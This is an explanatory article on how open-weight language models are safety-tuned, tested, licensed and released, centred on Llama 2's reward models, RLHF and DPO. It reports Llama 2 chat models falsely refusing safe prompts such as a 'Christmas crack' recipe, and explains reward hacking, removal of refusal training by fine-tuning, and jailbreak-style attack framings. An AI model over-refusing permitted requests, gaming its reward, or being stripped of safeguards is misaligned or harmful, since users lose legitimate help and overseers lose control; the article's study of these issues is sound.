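# How open-weight language models are safety-tuned, tested, licensed and released

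## Open-weight models: what is released and how it is made

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek's models. OpenAI and Google have also each published some weights alongside their commercial products. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls, and users reach it over the internet.

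Developers of open-weight models usually train them to decline harmful requests, test the result, choose a licence and upload the files. Developers of closed models do most of the same work, but once an open-weight model is released, anyone who downloads it has their own copy and can change it.

### What a download contains

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside the function that training sets. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes the weights from the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and from the inference code that runs it. Architectures and inference code are mostly public and fairly standard, while the weights are the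 expensive part to produce.

Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, while one with nearly 3 trillion takes up nearly 6 terabytes and needs a cluster of specialised processors. Developers often publish a model family, a set of models released under one name in several sizes and versions, so that users can pick one that fits their hardware.

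Someone who has the weights can run the model offline, without sending prompts to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts this among the benefits of openness. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists the low running cost, the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task, and the assurance that no provider can change or retire it. Some safety research also requires direct access to the weights.

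Anyone who has a copy can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The result is a derivative model, meaning one made by altering or further training a released model. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests is technically the same operation as fine-tuning it on a hospital's discharge letters.

The download also doesn't include the other software that runs with the model on the developer's servers. A hosted service often includes a filter model, which some developers call a guard model. This is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. Some developers publish a filter model alongside their main one and recommend using it, but people who run the weights on their own computers don't have to.

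### From text to a chat model

How a model responds to a request such as "Write an email that gets my colleague to send me her password" depends on which stages of training it has been through.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, mostly from the web, books and code, and at each position the model produces probabilities for the next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which is a model that has only been pretrained. A base model continues the text it is given. Given the request about the password, it might produce the email, or it might add "Make it look as if it came from the IT department", since such requests often have a second sentence. It may even produce a refusal if the pretraining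 text contained enough of them, but the developer has not yet trained it to converse or to decline requests.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, including safety training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. SFT works the same way as pretraining but uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. For the password request, an annotator might write an answer that declines to draft the email and suggests asking the IT department for proper access. After enough such examples, the model answers questions and declines requests similar to those declined in the examples.

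Writing good answers is slow, and a single example doesn't show which of two passable answers is better. Developers therefore collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Suppose the model responds to the password request once with a convincing fake notice about an expiring account, and once by declining and referring the user to the IT department. An annotator following the developer's guidelines marks the second answer as better. These guidelines contain much of the safety policy, because they determine which answer is preferred when helpfulness and caution conflict.

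A reward model turns those marks into a score. It is a second model, often a copy of the first with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, and developers train it on preference data or labels to score answers. In the usual formulation, if the two answers receive scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

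If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer B, and this rises to about 88% if B scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotators' choices. It can then score answers that no human has read.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model's own answers receive scores, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the password request, the model writes several answers, the reward model scores the refusals above the fake notices, and an update makes refusals more likely. Developers generally add a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Without it, the model tends to learn answers that read badly but score well because of errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on the preference data directly, raising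 the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and declines some requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate switch or list of banned topics, so more training can change it. AISI accordingly describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

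Developers test a chat model for two kinds of error. The first is a violation, which is an answer that the model's safety policy forbids, such as the fake notice. The violation rate is the share of test prompts that produce one. The second is a false refusal, in which the model refuses a request that the policy allows. For example, a poorly trained model may refuse "Write an email teaching my colleagues to spot password scams" because it shares most of its vocabulary with the harmful request. Developers need to measure both errors, since a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero but be useless. Fixed lists of prompts also miss what an inventive attacker would try, so developers add red teaming, in which people or programs try to draw out harmful answers so that the developer finds the faults before release.

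### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. Version 1.0 of OSI's Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. These freedoms depend on access to the materials a developer would want for changing the system, so the definition also requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". This means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to obtain the portions that are public or for sale.

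The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Critics argue that anything less than full access compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* responds that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers went on using everything else.

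The well-known releases fail even the milder test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe that OSI asks for. Some other releases are fuller. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code for a national model. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the Olmo models, adds EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. The lecture treats openness as a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models, which have a good part of their data published, somewhere in the middle.

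An open-source licence on the weights does not make a model open-source AI. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, according to OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Such licences are typically permissive, like MIT or Apache 2.0, and allow almost any use if notices are kept. Other developers write a custom licence with conditions on use, size of business, naming or region. They often attach an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the licence makes binding.

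Outsiders can measure how often a model refuses requests, but when its safety-training data is undisclosed, they cannot examine the example answers and preference pairs that taught it to refuse. The public learns about this data mainly from the technical reports that developers choose to write, and some developers are much more candid in them than others.

### The main families since 2023

The table follows Lambert's lists of key releases, shortened, with Llama 4, Gemma 4 and the newest models added.

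| Date | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | Llama 4; Qwen3 | Meta; Alibaba |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2; GLM-4.5 | Moonshot AI; Zhipu |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI |
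| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Google |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu |
| By October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon |

Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta then released Llama 2 publicly and allowed commercial use. For the next year or so, Meta and the French company Mistral supplied most of the prominent open models. Chinese developers have since become the main source. Of the ten key releases that Lambert lists for 2025 and 2026, nine are Chinese and the tenth is gpt-oss. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a hosted model only, then released an open-weight version later in the year.

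### How far open models trail closed ones

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, put the lag at two to five months in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story.

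*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure. It takes an open model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a stronger open release. The gap grows daily until a stronger open model is released, then drops, so any single number depends partly on the date of measurement. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

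Open models are much further behind on some tests than on others, which averages don't show. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 74% for the leader. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most other open models in the comparison stayed below 10%, 凤凰网 reports. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Its figures predate the latest models, but they are a reason to treat three or four months as an optimistic estimate. None of these comparisons includes any models that closed developers have built but not released.

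In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber security abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

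The gap also affects arguments about whether a particular release is dangerous. Developers often consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and sources already make possible. A model well behind its open rivals may add little risk, but one that leads them may add a good deal, even if a closed model passed it months ago. To find out how much, some developers run a worst-case fine-tuning test, which measures how dangerous their model could become if others trained it further for harm. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

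### Why a release cannot be undone

Suppose users find a wording of the password request that a model doesn't refuse. If the model is hosted, its developer can see the pattern in the logs, add the wording to a filter, suspend the accounts involved, retrain the model and, in a bad enough case, take it offline. AISI stresses that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because copies can circulate and run on private machines that nobody monitors.

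Such copies can still do harm even though they are a few months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Zhipu can publish a more cautious successor, and many users will switch to it for its other improvements, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it. A developer that wants to prevent a harmful use by technical means has to do so before uploading the model, because it cannot force later corrections on people who already have a copy.

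## The Llama 2 recipe, step by step

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as base models and chat models, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained a 34-billion-parameter size but held it back. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how the company taught the chat models to refuse harmful requests. In one of its examples, an early version that had learned only from example answers was asked for a scam email requesting $10,000 and wrote a plea from a robbed traveller. After further training, the final version declined the same request and called it unethical.

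### Leaving the pretraining data mostly unfiltered

Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources. It excluded some websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals but did no further filtering, so abusive and hateful text stayed in. Meta ran a toxicity classifier on a tenth of the corpus, and about 0.2% of the English documents scored 0.5 or higher. At that rate, the full corpus would include several billion tokens from such documents, if they are of average length.

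Meta had three reasons for leaving this text in. A model trained on hate speech is more useful for detecting it. Aggressive filters can also accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. Finally, Touvron and colleagues observed that models pretrained on less filtered data became reasonably safe with fewer safety-training examples, though they published no figures for this.

Some later evidence partly supports Meta's choice. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of 1-billion-parameter models trained on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the data. As the 4chan share rose, the base models wrote more toxic text, but toxicity also became easier to identify in their internal activations. When the researchers shifted those activations away from toxicity,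 models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic text than the model trained on none. Past a certain share, the benefit shrank. However, the models were very small, the main technique was not one Meta used, and abusive language is a different problem from dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

The decision had a drawback for the base models. On ToxiGen, a test that draws out hateful statements about minority groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest model of the previous generation. Post-training reduced the figure to 0.01%. But Meta also published the base models, with a warning that anyone deploying them should do substantial safety tuning first.

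### Example answers

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on public instruction datasets. Meta found that many of these lacked variety and quality, so it set aside millions of their examples and paid outside vendors to write better ones. Results improved notably with far less data, and Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples.

The people who wrote these answers had to pass four tests. One included questions on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta on 80% of the answers. Meta told annotators to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness wherever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. So the model's caution came partly from Meta's written policy and partly from its selection of annotators who agreed with the company.

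For the safety examples, annotators wrote a prompt that might draw out a harmful answer, then wrote the answer the model should give. Meta gave them three broad areas: crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on topics such as medicine or law. It also listed styles of attack, including role play, false premises and deliberate misspellings. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks, and then offered further information if possible.

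Meta collected only a few thousand human-written safety examples before changing method. The model's safe answers were already more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta also checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human ones. It therefore paid annotators to compare answers rather than write more of them.

### 1.4 million comparisons

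For the preference data, annotators wrote their own prompts and chose the better of two answers from different versions of the model. They rated each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that they cost about $8 million.

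Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Each new version of the chat model wrote somewhat differently from the last, so Meta gathered comparisons of its answers before the next round of training. As the model improved, the annotators' task became harder because the two answers were more often about equally good, and the share of "negligibly better" grades rose.

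Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines. For safety, they tried to provoke bad answers, chose the safer of two answers, and labelled whether each was safe. Meta discarded comparisons where the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining safety comparisons, only the preferred answer was safe in 18%, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%.

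### Why there are two reward models

Helpfulness and safety can conflict. When a user asked how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, the model explained the steps, and Meta's reward models scored the answer 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. When another user asked how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, the model refused, and the refusal scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

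A single reward model would have to give each of these answers one score and determine from the prompt whether a full answer or a refusal should score higher. Meta decided that this was too difficult for one model and trained separate ones for helpfulness and safety. Both started from a chat model, so they had the same knowledge as the model whose answers they scored. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to confident falsehoods.

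Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of safety and public comparisons. It trained the safety reward model on 90% safety data, including a public set from Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe.

The table gives the share of held-out comparisons on which each reward model agreed with the annotators. Guessing would score 50%.

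| Comparisons | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Safety, "negligibly better" or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness, all | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The average accuracies look poor mainly because many pairs of answers were close to a tie. When one answer was clearly safer, the safety model scored it higher 94% of the time. Specializing made much more difference for helpfulness, where the helpfulness model led the safety model by 7 points, than for safety, where the safety model led by less than 2. Meta didn't report results for a single reward model trained for both goals, so the case for having two is plausible but untested.

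### The ranking loss and its margin

To train the reward models, Meta used a ranking loss, a number that is large when the score of the chosen answer doesn't sufficiently exceed that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here r is the raw score, which can be any number, and m is a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. When m = 0, the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability that an annotator would choose that answer.

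Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 0.7, σ(0.7) is about 0.67, and the loss is 0.40. If the annotator marked the chosen answer as significantly better, m is 1, so σ(0.7 − 1) = σ(−0.3) is about 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. The scores are already in the right order, but the loss has doubled because the gap is smaller than the margin. The training step that widens the gap also gets larger, because its size is proportional to 1 − σ, which rises from 0.33 to 0.57.

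Meta tried two scales of margin on the helpfulness model. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gains were small. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. On "significantly better" pairs, the large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, but they slightly lowered it on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards the extremes, which Meta noted could be a problem later, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how scores are spread.

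Another limitation of a ranking loss is that it depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. A reward model trained this way could correctly rank two sets of bomb-making instructions without giving either a low score. This mattered because a third of Meta's safety comparisons were pairs of unsafe answers. Meta therefore added an auxiliary loss that trained the safety model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of unsafe answers it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

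### Combining the two scores

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each answer. Meta converted the raw scores to values between 0 and 1 and chose between them with a rule. If R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, the combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. Only the safety score counts for those prompts, and for any other answer that looks unsafe enough to score below 0.15 on safety. Otherwise, the helpfulness score counts.

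One prompt from the paper shows how much depends on the tag. A user who will take part in a comedy roast asks for spicy jokes. Touvron and colleagues print answers from several experimental versions of the model, with both scores for most of the answers. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying the rule to those scores.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined, with tag | Combined, without tag |
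|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes that include an insult about someone's mother | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A joke about wrinkles, with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| A refusal, followed by some milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| A refusal with general advice about humour | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The plain refusal scores highest with the tag, but without it the joke about wrinkles scores highest and the plain refusal outscores only the insult. The same two reward models would therefore push training in opposite directions depending on whether someone had marked the prompt as risky.

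The 0.15 cutoff is a rather weak safeguard for prompts that nobody tagged. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, so it seldom penalised a safe answer. But it caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, the reward for the rest would depend on helpfulness alone. The Ponzi answer, for example, has a safety score of 0.21, so it would receive 0.21 on a tagged prompt and 0.98 on an untagged one.

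### The penalty for drifting

Before using the combined score, Meta converted it back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, which made training more stable. It then subtracted a penalty:

$$R = \tilde{R}_c - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

The tilde marks the standardised score. π_θ is the model in training, and π_0 is the model at the start of this stage. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of π_θ's probability for an answer to π_0's, averaged over answers that π_θ generates. Meta set β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and to 0.005 for the two larger ones.

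If the new model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the logarithm of the ratio is 200 × ln 1.1, or about 19. With β at 0.01, the penalty is 0.19, which is small if the standardised scores have a standard deviation of 1. A much larger shift would need a much higher score to offset its penalty.

The penalty limits reward hacking, in which the chat model exploits errors in the reward model. Meta also checked for reward hacking by scoring the chat models with a separate reward model trained on public data. It saw no sign that these scores were diverging from those of its own reward models.

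### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta used human feedback to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It used two methods to improve the model's weights based on scores.

Rejection sampling is the simpler method. The model writes K answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the new example for that prompt. Meta then fine-tuned the model on these examples much as it had on the human-written ones. The method works because the best of K answers is usually much better than the typical one, and the difference grows with K. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, helps by making the answers more varied.

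Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of those answers, so they learned to refuse partly by imitating the larger model's refusals.

Meta trained RLHF-V3 only on answers from RLHF-V2 and found that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Training on the best answers had improved average performance but weakened a skill that few prompts required. In later rounds, Meta mixed in top answers from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

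Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that updates the model continually. The model writes one answer per prompt for a batch of prompts, and the rewards R for those answers determine the update. The next batch comes from the updated model, whereas in rejection sampling all the answers in a round come from the same fixed model. PPO is called "proximal" because it limits the size of each update. With Meta's clip setting of 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% relative to the model that wrote the answer does not improve the training objective any further.

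Meta used only rejection sampling up to RLHF-V4. After that, it applied PPO to the model from rejection sampling before sampling again. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, with 512 answers per batch. The largest model took about 330 seconds per iteration, so its runs took between 18 and 37 hours.

To isolate the effect of adversarial prompts in this stage, Meta compared an intermediate model trained with them to one trained without them. Adding the prompts raised the safety scores and removed many of the worst answers, while the helpfulness scores stayed about the same. However, these scores came from Meta's own reward model, the same kind of model that had supplied the training signal.

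### Safety context distillation

Even a poorly trained chat model answers more cautiously if the text before the prompt tells it to be "a safe and responsible assistant". Context distillation trains the model to be that cautious without the instruction.

Meta put safety instructions in front of adversarial prompts and had the model answer. It then fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without the instructions. Some instructions were generic, while others were tailored to the type of risk and included a template for the answer. For a prompt about fraud, the template was to decline, explain why and suggest legal alternatives. The tailored instructions raised safety scores more than the generic ones did.

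The technique also made some answers worse. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the ordinary model answered no and attributed the symbol to a 19th-century cartoonist. With the safety instruction added, the model gave a lecture about stereotypes that never mentioned the cartoonist. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

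That check removes answers that the instruction made less safe, but it doesn't measure helpfulness, so a vaguer answer with a slightly higher safety score would still pass.

### Ghost Attention

Meta used a similar method, called Ghost Attention, to keep the model following an instruction throughout a conversation. Early versions of the chat model would follow an instruction such as "Act as Napoleon" at first but stop after a few turns. Meta attached the instruction to every user message in a sample conversation and had the latest model write the replies. It then removed the instruction from all messages except the first and fine-tuned the model on the result, counting only errors in the final reply. This taught the model to behave as if the instruction were repeated at every turn.

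In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention recalled its assigned persona or hobby 100% of the time at turn 2, 10% at turn 4 and 0% at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it still recalled them 100% of the time at turn 20. Meta did not report the same measurement for safety instructions.

### What more safety data did

Meta also measured how much safety data a chat model needs and how much that data reduces its helpfulness. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. It fine-tuned the base model for two passes over each mixture and scored the six resulting models with its reward models.

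Average safety scores rose sharply as the share of safety data increased, and the very unsafe answers gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed level. Meta suggested that this was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data. If so, a developer who can afford less of that data might not get the same result.

False refusals rose, though the averages didn't show it. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the model's responses to two sets of prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases). On 210 borderline prompts, which sounded dangerous but weren't, they rose from 15% (about 32 cases) to 27% (about 57). For example, the model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it took "crack" to mean the illegal drug.

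Both results matter because they apply to different users. Someone who asks for holiday ideas will hardly ever meet a false refusal, but someone whose work or hobby involves words such as "kill", "bomb" or "drug" will meet them regularly. An average over ordinary prompts won't show this.

The safety reward model may be one reason training didn't correct this. Meta asked each of the six models what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained with no safety data described a spicy Thai dish, which was wrong but harmless, and the reward model gave its answer a safety score of 0.53. The model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan, and its answer scored 0.92. On a tagged prompt, reinforcement learning would therefore have encouraged the needless warning.

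Interconnects reports a popular theory that Meta ran reinforcement learning for too long. A reward model that agrees with people only 65 to 75% of the time has quirks, and a chat model trained against it for long enough will learn them. Overlong training may well have contributed, but it can't explain the rise within Meta's experiment, where every model had the same two passes of fine-tuning and only the amount of safety data changed.

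Outside tests after the release found a much larger problem with refusals of safe prompts. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. The 70-billion-parameter chat model fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Much of the difference came from Meta's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after this and other criticism. Anyone running the model could delete the system prompt, but the remaining refusals came from the weights. Even without the system prompt, the model fully refused 60% of the prompts that placed a violent word in an obviously safe setting, such as a video game.

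Touvron and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in the paper, writing that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far".

### What Meta left out

An outside team could follow Meta's steps but not repeat them exactly. Interconnects' *llama 2 from meta* points out that Meta never specified what it meant by publicly available sources and released neither the preference data nor the reward models. Meta also didn't name the websites it removed for privacy reasons. Without the reward models, outsiders can't check how widespread the dessert problem was or whether a different cutoff would have worked better than 0.15.

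The paper also omits some smaller details of the method: the size of the chat model from which each reward model started, the formula for the auxiliary safety loss, and the number of answers per prompt in rejection sampling. It describes the rule for combining the two scores only in its account of PPO, so it is unclear how Meta weighed safety against helpfulness in the four versions that used rejection sampling alone. It also doesn't explain how Meta chose which prompts to tag for safety, or how many it tagged, although the tag determines which of the two scores applies.

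Even so, Meta was then among the more open developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025, when its score fell by 29 points, or about half. The researchers changed many criteria that year, which may explain some of the fall.

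## Later recipes: direct preference training, open safety data and needless refusals

Llama 2's safety training needed two reward models, a rule for combining their scores and a slow reinforcement learning stage. For Llama 3, Meta kept the annotators and the repeated rounds but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by DPO, on data that came partly from the latest version of the model. Meta still trained a reward model and used it for rejection sampling, as it had for Llama 2.

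Meta also tried to reduce false refusals. It collected borderline prompts, which sound risky but deserve a helpful answer, and trained the model to answer them while refusing harmful prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to be comparably safe, and it was worse at distinguishing borderline prompts from harmful ones. Using one data mix for a whole model family would therefore probably leave the small model too permissive or make the large one too cautious.

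### How DPO works

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, present DPO as another way to pursue the goal of PPO, which is a high reward without too much drift from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. For a given reward r and penalty strength β, the ideal solution is known. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

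$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to one prompt and cancels when we compare them. Putting this reward into the usual formula for predicting an annotator's choice gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(\rho_c - \rho_r)\right)$$

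Here ρ_c is the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) for the chosen answer, and ρ_r is the same log-ratio for the rejected one. The loss doesn't include a reward model because the ratio of the two models' probabilities replaces the reward model's score.

Suppose the chosen answer is a refusal, the rejected one is a scam email, and β is 0.1. After some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the refusal and −3 for the email. The refusal is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the email about a twentieth as probable. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. It was 0.69 at the start, when the trained model was identical to the reference model and both log-ratios were zero.

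The loss depends only on the difference, as it did for Llama 2's reward models. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, but both answers would then be less probable than before. The lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody compared. So DPO can teach a model to avoid one harmful answer without making the intended refusal more likely. Meta added a term to Llama 3's loss that directly favours the chosen answer, which counteracts this.

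DPO's main advantage is convenience, since it can train on a fixed file of pairs from any source, without generating and scoring new answers along the way. Lambert and colleagues chose it because it was simple and low-cost, not because they had shown that PPO was worse. Of the variants they tried, they used the one that worked best, which divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Without this division, a long answer can have a much larger log-ratio than a two-line refusal simply because it has more tokens.

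### The safety data in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Meta described Llama 3's safety data but didn't publish it. The Allen Institute for AI has published the prompts and answers for two of its recipes. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and covers only post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe that covers every stage from pretraining onwards. Both recipes take their safety prompts from the same three public datasets.

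CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are unsafe, but others are incomplete, impossible to answer with certainty, beyond what the model can do, or addressed to it as if it were a person. The dataset also includes similar-looking requests that the model should answer. WildJailbreak contains plain requests and requests disguised by elaborate framing, with harmful and harmless examples of each. WildGuardMix was built to train a filter model. Its training set has 86,759 items, according to *WildGuard* (2024), and combines synthetic prompts, real chatbot conversations and examples from human annotators.

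The table shows how many prompts each recipe took from these datasets. The Olmo 3 columns are for Instruct, the version that answers without reasoning first.

| Dataset | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO | Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,983 | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 26,356 | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 26,356 | 49,373 | 12,037 |
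| Share of all prompts | 11.8% | 15.0% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

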